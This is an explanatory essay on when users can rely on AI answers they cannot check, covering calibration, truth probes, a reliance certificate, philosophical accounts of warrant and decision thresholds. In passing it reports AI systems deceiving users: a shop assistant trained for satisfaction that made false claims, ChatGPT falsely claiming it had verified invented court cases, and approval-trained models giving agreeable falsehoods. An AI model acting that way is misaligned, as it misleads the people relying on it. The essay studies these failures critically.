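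In a comparison by Ding on 50 science questions, GPT-4.1 mini's stated confidence had a calibration error of 32 points on the questions where it gave a usable number. Estimating confidence from how consistent the model's answers were gave an error of 30 points. Combining these two signals with the probability the model gave to its own answer being true reduced the error to 13 points. The differences are uncertain because there were so few questions.

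Good calibration overall does not rule out a lean. If model B gives 90% confidence for every answer about the clinics, it is perfectly calibrated, because 900 of its 1,000 answers are right. Its count of open clinics is still 100 too low, because all 400 of its yeses are right but only 500 of its 600 noes (83%) are. A model calibrated separately for yes and no would give 100% confidence for the yeses and 83% for the noes. The user could then expect about 100 of the noes to be open clinics and add them to the 400 yeses to get the right total. Testers who have an answer key should therefore check calibration separately for yes and no, and for each subject where they suspect a lean.

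### Reading internal states

A truth probe examines the numbers a model's network produces while processing a statement, rather than the model's answer. At each layer, the network represents every piece of the text as a long list of numbers. Researchers record these lists for many statements they have labeled true or false. To build the simplest probe, they average the lists for the true statements and subtract the average for the false ones, which gives a direction. The further a new statement's list lies along that direction, the more likely the probe is to classify the statement as true.

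A probe could help when a model asserts something that its internal signals mark as false. The shop assistant that Liang and colleagues trained for customer satisfaction may have been such a case, since its false claims did not seem to come from confusion about the facts. A probe is less likely to help with a myth that the model has learned as fact, because the network may represent the myth the same way it represents truths.

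Tan and colleagues' results fit this. They trained probes on one set of questions and tested them on another. The probes scored a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one 86–92% of the time when the model's errors varied, but 69–79% when they were self-consistent. Semantic entropy did much worse on the self-consistent errors. Adding a second probe, which reads a different model's activations as that model processes the same answer, raised the figure for these errors to 79–88%.

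Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object to three assumptions behind most truth probes:

- **Truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one line.** A probe built this way must call every statement true or false, even if the model has no information about it.
- **The labels match what the model has learned.** Researchers know that "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model may never have encountered Bissau. The probe may then learn the researchers' labels rather than anything the model represents.
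- **The signal is in the last piece of text.** Many probes read only the final period of "Boston is in the US.", although the claim is already complete at "US".

To test these assumptions, they gave 16 models true and false statements about cities, medicines and words, along with statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Probes with only two classes, true and false, often confidently labeled the invented statements as one or the other. These probes also did worse on subjects they had not been trained on. A new probe that reads the whole statement and allows a third class, "neither", did better on both invented statements and new subjects. In that probe, the directions for truth and falsehood were not opposites.

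The models had only about 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the statements were simple claims in English, so it's unclear how well the new probe would work on a large commercial assistant or on a forecast about a bus line. Even a perfect probe would show only what the model has learned, so if the model has learned a myth, the probe would classify the myth as true.

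### The reliance certificate

Vardi and Sedoc designed a check, which they call a reliance certificate, for choices between two options with no readily verifiable right answer. It combines repetition, rewording and changes of context. The certificate is meant as evidence of "epistemic warrant", by which they mean the range of situations in which a recommendation is supported. They deliberately don't define "supported" or specify which situations are reasonable to consider.

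One of their examples is whether a laptop or a tablet is preferable for college students. Suppose a model recommends the laptop. The certificate then tests that recommendation in four tiers:

| Tier | What changes | Example | Category if the first reversal comes here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The same question ten more times | No Warrant |
| 1 | The wording, but not the decision | "A tablet or a laptop?"; "Which is worse?"; "university students" | No Warrant |
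| 2 | The context becomes narrower | Engineering students; art students | Conditional Warrant |
| 3 | The context becomes broader or shifts to a related one | All students; high-school students | Basic Warrant |

A recommendation that passes all four tiers gets Strong Warrant. A single reversal fails a tier, and passing a later tier cannot make up for it. When asked which option is worse, the model has to answer "tablet" to be consistent.

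If the model recommends a laptop throughout tiers 0 and 1 but a tablet for art students, the recommendation gets Conditional Warrant. This means the answer depends on what the student studies, not that a laptop is wrong for college students in general. If the model recommends a laptop for every kind of college student but a tablet for high-school students, the recommendation gets Basic Warrant and is best limited to college students.

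Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the variations, with an average of 4.2 at tier 1 and eight each at tiers 2 and 3. Eighteen people judged how 24 of the variations related to the original questions, and the majority agreed with the intended tier for 23.

#### The tests

Vardi and Sedoc applied the certificate to 100 questions on 22 topics taken from collections of real chatbot conversations. Results varied widely across the seven models. GPT-5.6 Sol's recommendations got No Warrant on 25 questions and Strong Warrant on 36, while Llama 3.1 8B's recommendations got No Warrant on 81.

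Nobody can observe true levels of warrant, so the researchers looked for patterns that should appear if the certificate works. For the first test, they used 40 further questions in ten sets of four, with one question per category in each set. Subject experts wrote half of the sets, and the researchers wrote the rest and had experts review them. For all six models tested, the average category rose or stayed the same at each step in the expected order. A statistical test supported the ordering for every model except GPT-4.1 nano, whose recommendations got No Warrant on 36 of the 40 questions.

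Getting the exact category right was harder. The certificate matched the expected one on 30% of the questions for GPT-4.1 nano and 60% for GPT-5.6 Sol, where random matching would give 25%. But on the 30 questions for which experts had also named the better option, every model recommendation that received a certificate above No Warrant matched the experts' choice.

The second test compared the certificate with human agreement. Sixty-three people answered the 100 questions, with about 21 answers to each, and the researchers calculated

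consensus = |votes for option 1 − votes for option 2| ÷ total votes

Consensus scores range from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous vote. Stronger warrant went with greater consensus for all seven models, and the link was statistically significant for six, with rank correlations from 0.37 to 0.59. The link remained after the researchers accounted for how long people took to answer, so it probably doesn't just reflect how hard the questions were. Most of the information came from the earlier tiers, and tier 3 added no significant information for any model.

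The certificate also detects problems that a model's stated confidence does not reveal. One question was whether a musician would do better to sell 100 tickets in a 100-seat venue or 750 in a 1,000-seat one. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 mini both gave their confidence as 100%, but their recommendations changed when the question was repeated and reworded, so both models got No Warrant.

#### A false lean that passes

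A stable lean away from the truth could still earn the highest category. Suppose alarming news coverage led a model to answer that nuclear power has caused more deaths per unit of electricity than coal. Coal has in fact caused far more, mainly through air pollution. The model answers "nuclear" ten times out of ten, and still does when the options are swapped. Asked which has caused *fewer* deaths, it answers "coal". Its answers about Europe, the past twenty years, and energy in general follow the same pattern. No tier contains a reversal, so the certificate assigns Strong Warrant to a false answer.

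Human consensus may not expose the problem. If most people have seen the same coverage, they will agree with each other and with the model, which would count in the certificate's favor in the second test. People can also disagree about a question that has a clear answer. When Vardi and Sedoc asked whether coal or solar has the greater environmental impact for the same amount of energy, consensus was only 0.27, equivalent to 14 votes against 8. The expert judgments in the first test are better evidence, but experts can also share a mistaken belief.

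A model that ignores context also passes the certificate more easily. One that recommends laptops to everyone, including art students who would be better off with a tablet, will get a stronger category than one that recommends tablets to those students. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model may give every recommendation Strong Warrant, so they say organizations should first try a model on varied questions and see whether the categories vary too. They also note that a model can be systematically wrong because of missing knowledge, poor reasoning or bias, and that asking more questions won't correct this.

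The certificate can test only a few of the possible variations, and the ones it misses can only make a recommendation look better supported than it is. Someone who knows the subject could write more relevant variations than an automatic procedure does. The current version handles only choices between two options. A recommendation's category also does not settle whether to act on it, because a recommendation good enough for a minor, reversible decision may need more scrutiny when the stakes are high.

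Vardi and Sedoc distinguish warrant from correctness, so the nuclear example is not a failure by their standard. But it matters to a user who reads "Strong Warrant" as "probably true". The certificate is most useful to that user as a warning. There is little reason to act on a recommendation that changes when the options swap places, but one that never changes may be either well supported or consistently wrong.

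The table compares all of these checks.

| Check | What it can catch | Would it catch a stable false lean? | Assumption it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the question | Guesses that vary | No | A model that repeats an answer is usually right |
| Consistency rules | Contradictions between related answers | Only if the lean depends on the wording | Errors lead to contradictions, and the tester finds them |
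| Agreement between models | Mistakes that only some of the models make | Only if another model doesn't share it | The models' errors are mostly independent |
| Debate or counter-evidence | Claims that an opponent or a document can refute | Sometimes | Someone has the missing facts, and the judge can recognize a good rebuttal |
| Stated confidence | Answers the model rates as doubtful | Only if the model is calibrated separately for each kind of answer | Calibration measured with an answer key carries over to new questions |
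| Truth probe | Claims that conflict with the model's internal signals | Sometimes, but probably not if the model learned the falsehood as fact | The training labels are right, and the signal carries over to new subjects |
| Reliance certificate | Recommendations that change with repetition, wording or context | No | Stable recommendations are usually well supported, and the variations cover the situations that matter |

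## When reliance stops being warranted

A user who cannot check an answer still has to decide what to do with it. Suppose a woman who takes a daily heart tablet asks a model on Saturday night whether the cold remedy she has bought interacts with the tablet, and the model answers yes. She can't understand the medical pages she finds online, and she has nobody to ask until Monday.

Philosophers use "warrant" for whatever justifies believing an answer like this one. The reliance certificate uses the word more narrowly, for how many situations a recommendation holds in. A true belief can still lack warrant in the philosophers' sense. Schneider (2024), in *Chatbot Epistemology*, imagines a deluded person making up directions to a coffeehouse on Union Street, where one happens to have opened the day before. A listener who believed the directions would have a true belief but would not know that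 there was a coffeehouse there.

### Three accounts of warrant

According to reliabilism, a belief is warranted if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer knows this. People can know there is a cup in front of them by looking, even if they have no idea how vision works. Similarly, the woman's belief about a drug interaction is warranted if the model is nearly always right about such interactions, even if she has never wondered about its accuracy. Her belief is unwarranted if the model tends to warn people off harmless combinations, even though she can't detect this from her own experience.

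Philosophers disagree about whether language models meet the reliabilist standard. Schneider concludes from their hallucinations, sycophancy and other faults that they currently do not. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, thinks they come close, because they reliably pass on information that people have already established. Both verdicts are too general. A list of faults doesn't establish how often a model is wrong about drugs, and Schneider herself says any judgment should be relative to the system in question.

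In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) doubts that an overall rate of true answers for chatbots would make sense. Chatbots differ from each other, developers keep changing them, and their accuracy depends on the topic and the wording of the prompt. When a chatbot stops giving an answer that people publicly denounced, its developer may have improved it in general or fixed only that answer.

This is an example of what philosophers call the generality problem. Suppose the model is right on 95% of health questions but only 60% of questions about rarely combined drugs, and the woman's question is about such drugs. Her belief came from a process that is 95% reliable under one description and 60% reliable under the other. Reliabilists need a rule for choosing between the descriptions. For a practical decision, it makes sense to use the narrowest group of questions for which somebody has enough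 measurements, so here she should go by the 60%.

In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek developed "computational reliabilism", a version of reliabilism for computer simulations too complex for anyone to follow step by step. On this view, scientists can be justified in believing a simulation's results without being able to inspect how it reached them. The justification comes from testing the program against known solutions and real measurements, checking that the results hold when the assumptions change, the program's record of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. In the drug case, the woman can be justified in relying on the model without an explanation of its inner workings, but only if somebody has compared its answers with pharmacologists' answers, because a false lean can persist however the question is worded.

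Other philosophers think that a reliable source doesn't justify a belief unless the believer has evidence that the source is reliable. In a well-known example from Laurence BonJour, a man called Norman is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant but has no reason to think that he is. One day he comes to believe that the president is in New York, and he is right. BonJour considers the belief irrational, because from Norman's own point of view it is a hunch. On this view, the woman's belief is unwarranted until she has some positive reason to think the model is reliable.

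How much evidence she needs depends on the standard. Schneider describes a demanding one, crediting Steven Gubka. Users must be able to tell how the system generated the output, where its reasons came from, and that nobody tampered with it, and they must be able to trace mistakes. Otherwise, they must at least be confident that experts can do these things. Ordinary users can't make these checks themselves, and even an expert may lack access to a company's system. A more modest standard would require only good evidence that the model is usually right about drug interactions, which a trustworthy published test could provide.

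Hila's account falls between the two. Hila argues that people have "reflective knowledge" when they understand why a claim is true or, failing that, consistently evaluate the reliability of their sources, and that they have a duty to apply these standards in their own areas of competence. The woman can't work out why the drugs interact, but she can ask how well her source has done on such questions. A pharmacist should be able to do both. Hila's larger worry is that experts who rely on models to understand things for them will gradually lose their own understanding. If pharmacists did so, eventually nobody would be able to write the answer key.

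The third account, default trust, is less demanding. It allows people to believe what others tell them unless they have a reason for doubt. Otherwise children could hardly learn anything, because they would have to check what adults say before they knew enough to check it. The woman has no particular reason to doubt the model, so her belief is warranted if the same default applies to machines.

### Whether default trust extends to machines

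Thomas Reid, an 18th-century Scottish philosopher, based our default trust in what others say on two natural inclinations, to tell the truth and to believe what we are told. A chatbot's user may well be inclined to believe it, but trusting it by default makes sense only if the chatbot has something like an inclination to tell the truth.

He and Yang (2025), quoted in Mizrahi's *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (2025), propose a Reidian view of this kind. On their view, a belief based on a machine's statement has initial justification if the machine "robustly performs" artificial propensities for veracity and cautiousness. The shop assistant that Liang and colleagues trained for customer satisfaction lacked a propensity for veracity, so a customer who believed it would get no justification from this principle, and could not tell this from the assistant's manner. The view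 therefore helps the woman only if the model is disposed to tell the truth, which she cannot check.

Some philosophers would stop the argument earlier because they deny that machines can testify at all, but whether an output counts as testimony doesn't settle whether to believe it. Freiman writes in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* that accepted theories commonly reject machine testimony, and most of them require an intention to communicate. Wheeler (2020) argues in *Reliabilism and the Testimony of Robots* that at least some robots can testify. Magnus thinks chatbots cannot be sincere, because sincerity requires a gap between what one believes and what one says, and they have no beliefs in the usual sense. But he readily believes a retailer's website when it lists a product as out of stock, even though the website isn't sincere either.

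Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, suggests leaving the definitions unchanged and modeling an AI system as if it were a human testifier, much as scientists use one system as a model of another. This can give useful answers when the two are alike in the ways that matter, but for default trust they seem not to be. A stranger who gives directions usually has nothing to gain by misleading anyone and knows the streets from walking them. A chatbot may have learned in training to say what people approve of, and the experiments on RLHF and warmth show that such training can increase false answers. That is a general reason for doubt, so default trust would not protect the woman even if it extended to machines.

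A related dispute is whether a language model can be an epistemic authority, meaning a source far better placed than you are to know about some subject. As Mizrahi recounts, the usual view requires an authority to know or understand the subject, which a system without beliefs cannot do. Rico Hauswald, in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025), sees three ways to respond: deny that models are authorities, accept that they have beliefs, or revise the usual view. He revises the usual view, arguing that deferring to a model means treating its outputs as strong enough indicators of the truth to believe what they suggest. The outputs are suitable for this insofar as they are reliably related to the truth.

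Mizrahi has two arguments against calling language models authorities. They don't deserve epistemic respect if they are "bullshit machines" in Frankfurt's sense, or if they cannot take responsibility for their outputs. Both arguments may show that a model isn't an authority without showing that nobody should rely on one. A thermometer has no concern for the truth and cannot take responsibility for its mistakes, yet parents are right to rely on it when a child feels hot.

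Responsibility can still affect how reliable a source is. A pharmacist who gives careless advice may lose her license, so she has a reason to take care, and her customers know it. A company that had to pay for its model's harmful errors would have a similar reason. But this incentive applies only to errors that somebody notices, and a bias that no user can detect may cost the company nothing.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

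Without a default to fall back on, the woman needs evidence that she can judge without knowing pharmacology. In "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), Alvin Goldman identified five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between two experts who disagree. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, consider how far these apply to chatbots.

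| Kind of evidence | How a novice could use it with two pharmacists | How well it works for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Their arguments | See whether one of them leaves the other's objection unanswered | Poorly, because a model can argue fluently for either side |
| Agreement from other experts | Ask more pharmacists | Only as far as the sources make different mistakes |
| Appraisals by people who can judge expertise | Look for licenses and qualifications | Partly: specialists can test answers on one subject, but cannot vouch for the whole system |
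| Interests and biases | Find out who profits from a sale | Partly: the developer's interests are visible, but the effects of training mostly are not |
| Track record | Find out how their past advice turned out | Best, if someone else keeps the record and it covers similar questions |

A novice judging arguments has to go by how well each expert seems to argue. This works to some extent with human experts because, as Magnus explains, a person who learns to talk like a physicist usually picks up some physics. Training a model to reproduce the style of experts breaks that connection. In the conspiracy-theory experiments, for example, GPT-4o persuaded people about equally well whichever side it argued.

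Goldman warned against relying only on the number of experts who agree. If a guru's followers believe whatever he says, their agreement adds no evidence beyond his own word. Models that share training text do not always give the same answers, but when they agree, their agreement can overstate the evidence in the same way.

Heersmink and colleagues use Jumbly Grindrod's phrase "epistemic responsibility gap" for the problem with expert appraisals. For most instruments, at least some experts understand how the instrument works and can confirm that it is working correctly. Nobody can currently confirm this for everything a chatbot produces. A model also tends to be less reliable on subjects that its training data barely cover, and users cannot find out which subjects those are because the data are secret. A model that passes a medical exam has a track record, but the exam may not have covered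 the woman's two drugs.

According to Heersmink and colleagues, users can check a model's answers in two ways, no matter how much about the model is kept secret. They can compare an answer with what they already know, and they can look it up elsewhere. Neither helps a person who knows nothing about the subject and can't judge the other sources. Heersmink and colleagues also argue that the burden should not fall on users alone, because part of being trustworthy is signaling what one can and cannot do.

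### Why a source cannot vouch for itself

The woman could ask the model how reliable it is about drug interactions. Jonathan Vogel's paper "Reliabilism Leveled" (2000) contains the classic example of the problem with this. A driver called Roxanne believes whatever her fuel gauge shows, although she has no evidence that it works. When the gauge reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and that the gauge was therefore right this time. After weeks of this, she has a long list of successes and concludes that the gauge is reliable, although she has never looked in the tank.

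Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and it is a problem for reliabilism in particular. If the gauge works, Roxanne's beliefs about the tank came from a reliable process, and so did her beliefs about the gauge's readings. Reliabilists have difficulty explaining why the conclusion she draws from them is not warranted too. In 2002 Stewart Cohen extended the problem to every theory on which a source can give people knowledge before they know that it is reliable, which includes many default-trust views. Requiring evidence of reliability first avoids the problem, but that evidence must come from a source whose reliability also needs evidence. Philosophers have not agreed on a solution.

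They agree far more widely that Roxanne's procedure is worthless as a test. One explanation is that it could never have counted against the gauge, because a broken gauge would have produced an equally perfect list. The same reasoning applies to a model's description of itself. Suppose 99% of reliable models and 97% of unreliable ones would say they are reliable. A user who was 50% confident that a model was reliable should be only about 50.5% confident after hearing it say so.

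Magnus recounts a 2023 incident in which two lawyers submitted court opinions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had confirmed them in legal databases, though it had no way to consult any database.

Asking a second model can be a milder version of the same mistake, because the second model may have learned the same falsehood, in which case its agreement is not independent evidence. An answer key written by a model has the same weakness.

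### The argument from track record

Checking a source against known answers avoids the circularity, as looking in the tank does. If the checks show that the source is right more often than you are, one argument holds that you will be right most often by adopting its verdicts outright. Weighing them against your own reasons would bring back some of your mistakes. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) traces this argument to the philosophers Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski. Lange calls the machine version of this view AI Preemptionism, because the output preempts the user's own reasons.

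Lange rejects preemption in favor of a "total evidence" view, on which users add the output to whatever else they know. How much the two views differ depends on what the user knows. Suppose a model correctly classifies 90% of safe drug combinations and 90% of unsafe ones, and a man uses it to check two drugs, which it classifies as safe together. If he would otherwise have put the chance that they are safe at 40%, the model's answer should raise it to 86%, close to the 90% he would reach under preemption by adopting the verdict outright. But if he fainted the last time he combined them, he might have started at 2%, and the answer should raise that only to 16%, whereas under preemption he would ignore the fainting and still reach 90%.

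On Lange's account, people should normally defer to a system that has demonstrated its superiority, but should withhold or revisit that deference in any of four situations:

- The question is outside the area in which somebody validated the system.
- Evidence suggests systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

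All four can miss a hidden bias. If nobody has evidence of the bias and other systems share it, a user who knows little about the subject has no reason not to defer. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the initial demonstration of superiority. Lange sets a high standard for this and thinks few current AI systems will easily meet it. He thinks narrow-purpose medical imaging systems with rigorous clinical validation are among the closest.

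Lukas Finnveden, who has written about how AI could improve human reasoning, proposes building a track record from questions whose answers the models have never seen. A tester could use events that happened after the training data ended, or unpublished experimental results. Developers cannot have trained the models on these answers, so the models cannot have memorized them. For example, a tester could ask which interactions of a new drug will appear in a forthcoming trial. But this tests prediction, and the woman needs the model to recall an interaction that pharmacologists already know about, so she would learn more from a private set of questions from pharmacologists.

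Good results on checkable questions don't by themselves show that a model will be accurate on questions nobody can easily check. Both kinds of question may require the same skills, but developers can reward correct answers only when they can check them. Otherwise, they can often reward only answers that people approve of. A model could therefore learn to give agreeable answers to questions nobody can check, even if it learns to answer checkable ones accurately.

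Researchers could test whether training on human approval makes a model lean toward or away from the truth on questions nobody can check. They would choose questions that are expensive but possible to settle, and train a model on them using only human approval, as if the answers could not be found. They would then pay to find the answers and measure the model's errors in each direction. If the model leaned one way, they should expect a lean on questions that really can't be checked too.

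Finding no lean would support reliance, but testing one subject would not be enough. If researchers tested ten randomly chosen subjects and found no lean in any, there could still be a lean in up to about 30% of all subjects, according to the 3/n rule for random samples, applied to subjects instead of answers. With sixty subjects, the limit would fall to about 5%. Uncheckable subjects cannot be part of such a sample, so the result would apply to them only if there were reason to think they resemble the tested subjects in the ways that cause leans.

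### When an unseen lean changes the decision

A lean matters to the woman if it would change what she should do. Suppose that 20% of cold remedies interact with tablets like hers, and that the model says yes to 80% of the pairs that interact. The effect of its yes then depends on how often it says yes to harmless pairs. The chance that a claim is true after a yes is

(prior × yes-rate on true claims) ÷ (prior × yes-rate on true claims + (1 − prior) × yes-rate on false claims)

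where the prior is the chance before the answer, in this case 20%. The table applies this to 1,000 similar pairs, of which 200 interact.

| | False-yes rate of 0.1 | False-yes rate of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct yeses | 160 | 160 |
| Mistaken yeses | 80 | 320 |
| Chance that a yes is correct | 67% | 33% |
| Net gain from acting on every yes | +80 | −160 |

The last row assumes that skipping the remedy gains one unit if the drugs interact and loses one unit if they don't. This would be roughly right if the interaction caused a night of dizziness and the untreated cold caused an equally miserable night. She should then skip the remedy if the chance of an interaction is above 50%. She should therefore act on a yes from a model with the lower false-yes rate and ignore a yes from a model with the higher rate, even though both answers would be worded identically.

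Both models have a positive truth-tracking score (0.7 and 0.4), so a model can track the truth and still lead her to the wrong decision. The right decision also depends on the prior. If half of all such pairs interacted, a yes would be right 67% of the time even at the higher false-yes rate, and she should act on it.

The stakes are rarely equal. Acting on a claim is worthwhile when its chance of being true, multiplied by the gain, exceeds its chance of being false, multiplied by the loss. This gives the threshold

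chance of being true > loss ÷ (gain + loss)

If the interaction could put her in hospital, avoiding it might be worth nine times as much as relief from a cold. The threshold then falls to 1 ÷ (9 + 1), or 10%. The prior of 20% is already above that, so only a no from the model could justify taking the remedy. If the model had the rates in the first column, a no would reduce the chance of an interaction to about 5%, and she could take it. If the model missed half of the real interactions instead of a fifth, a no would leave the chance at about 12%, and she should still skip it. With these stakes, she has to worry about the model leaning toward reassurance.

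In practice, she doesn't know the model's error rates. Suppose the stakes are again equal and her best estimate of the false-yes rate is 0.1, but the true rate could plausibly be 0.4. She skips the remedy if she acts on her best estimate but takes it if she acts on the worst plausible rate.

A compromise is to weigh the two possibilities by how likely each is. The table shows an average gain of 80 units per 1,000 pairs if the model has no lean and a loss of 160 if it does. Acting on the model's yeses is therefore worthwhile on average only if the chance of a lean is below one in three. Someone who gives a lean a 40% chance should not act, even though her best estimate, that there is no lean, favors acting.

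Planning for the worst case avoids the loss of 160 but gives up the gain of 80. That is reasonable when a mistake would be irreversible, or when nobody can say how likely the lean is. Users who plan this way also need measurements to limit which possibilities count as plausible. Outputs alone are compatible with a model that is always wrong, so a user who treated every possibility as plausible would never rely on any model.

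### Making an answer checkable

Sometimes a model can supply something that a person or a simple program can verify, so nobody has to rely on the model. In "Sharing AI progress in mathematics" (October 6, 2026), OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a program can check each step. OpenAI acknowledged that the results without such proofs could contain errors, according to "OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released" (The Next Web, October 2026).

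Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking a formal one is mechanical. The checker applies fixed rules of logic and was not trained on text, so the model's misconceptions do not affect its result. If the checker accepts the proof, it no longer matters how the model found the proof or how reliable the model is in general.

A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript, because the checker only confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement. Suppose the formal version of a theorem about whole numbers accidentally assumes a number that is both greater than 5 and less than 3. No such number exists, so any conclusion follows, and the checker would accept a correct proof of a statement with no content. But reading the statement is usually much less work than reading the whole proof.

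The checked manuscripts don't show how reliable the others are. They are correct because they passed the check, so they would be equally correct if the model were wrong most of the time and its failures had been left without formal proofs. To estimate the error rate of the unchecked manuscripts, a mathematician would have to examine a random sample of them.

Few everyday questions allow anything as strict as a formal proof. But the model could quote the sentence about the interaction from the official leaflet for the woman's tablet, and she could find it there herself. She would then be relying on the leaflet instead of the model. This works less well when the source takes expertise to interpret. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors who had the right answer often gave it up when a source seemed to support the wrong one.

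### Conditions for relying on an unchecked answer

Reliabilism allows a belief to be warranted even if nobody has ever measured the source. A user can't base a decision on reliability that nobody knows about, though, so the conditions below require evidence. They don't require her to have collected it herself. She can rely on an answer that she cannot check if all of them hold:

1. **Someone has measured this version of the model on questions of this kind.** The generality problem means that an average over other questions can be badly wrong for hers.
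2. **The evidence comes from outside the model, and from sources that do not share its errors.** Otherwise the test is like Roxanne's and could not have exposed a fault.
3. **The answer still justifies the action after allowing for a plausible lean.** This follows from the threshold calculation, and it requires separate rates for false yeses and false noes. For a serious or irreversible decision, the answer should pass at the worst plausible rates. For a minor one, a weighted average is enough.
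4. **If nobody can check questions of this kind, there is a specific reason to expect the measured rates to carry over.** A track record on checkable questions does not supply that reason.
5. **The user has no evidence of her own that outweighs the answer.** The man who fainted shows why even a reliable model's verdict should not replace everything the user knows.

### Doctors and reference books

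These conditions would be too strict if they ruled out relying on doctors or medical dictionaries, and they may seem to. Hardly any patients know how often their doctor is wrong, let alone in which direction, and few readers of a medical dictionary have seen a test of its accuracy.

For the most part they don't forbid it, because other people have measured the doctor's reliability. Examiners tested her on questions she did not write. Colleagues see some of her decisions, patients come back when a treatment fails, and a regulator can take away her license. A patient who knows roughly how this works has evidence of reliability that doesn't depend on the doctor's word. Doctors also differ from each other in training and experience, so a second opinion can expose some mistakes.

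A different advantage of a reference book is that every reader of an edition sees the same sentence about the same two drugs. If one pharmacist among thousands of readers spots an error, the publisher can correct it for everyone. A chatbot may write its answer for one person, and no expert may ever read it. A developer could partly make up for this by having pharmacists regularly grade a random sample of real answers.

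The objection has some force where doctors share a mistake. For decades, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. In the 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that a bacterium causes many of them. A patient who asked for a second opinion in 1970 would probably have heard the same wrong explanation twice. By the conditions above, that patient had less reason to rely on the doctors than it seemed, because their agreement did not come from independent sources. This seems right, even though the patient had no better option and acted reasonably.

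The conditions can also favor a machine. If pharmacologists had tested a model's knowledge of drug interactions on thousands of drug pairs and published both of its error rates, and nobody had tested the local doctor's, a patient would have better evidence for relying on the model than on the doctor.
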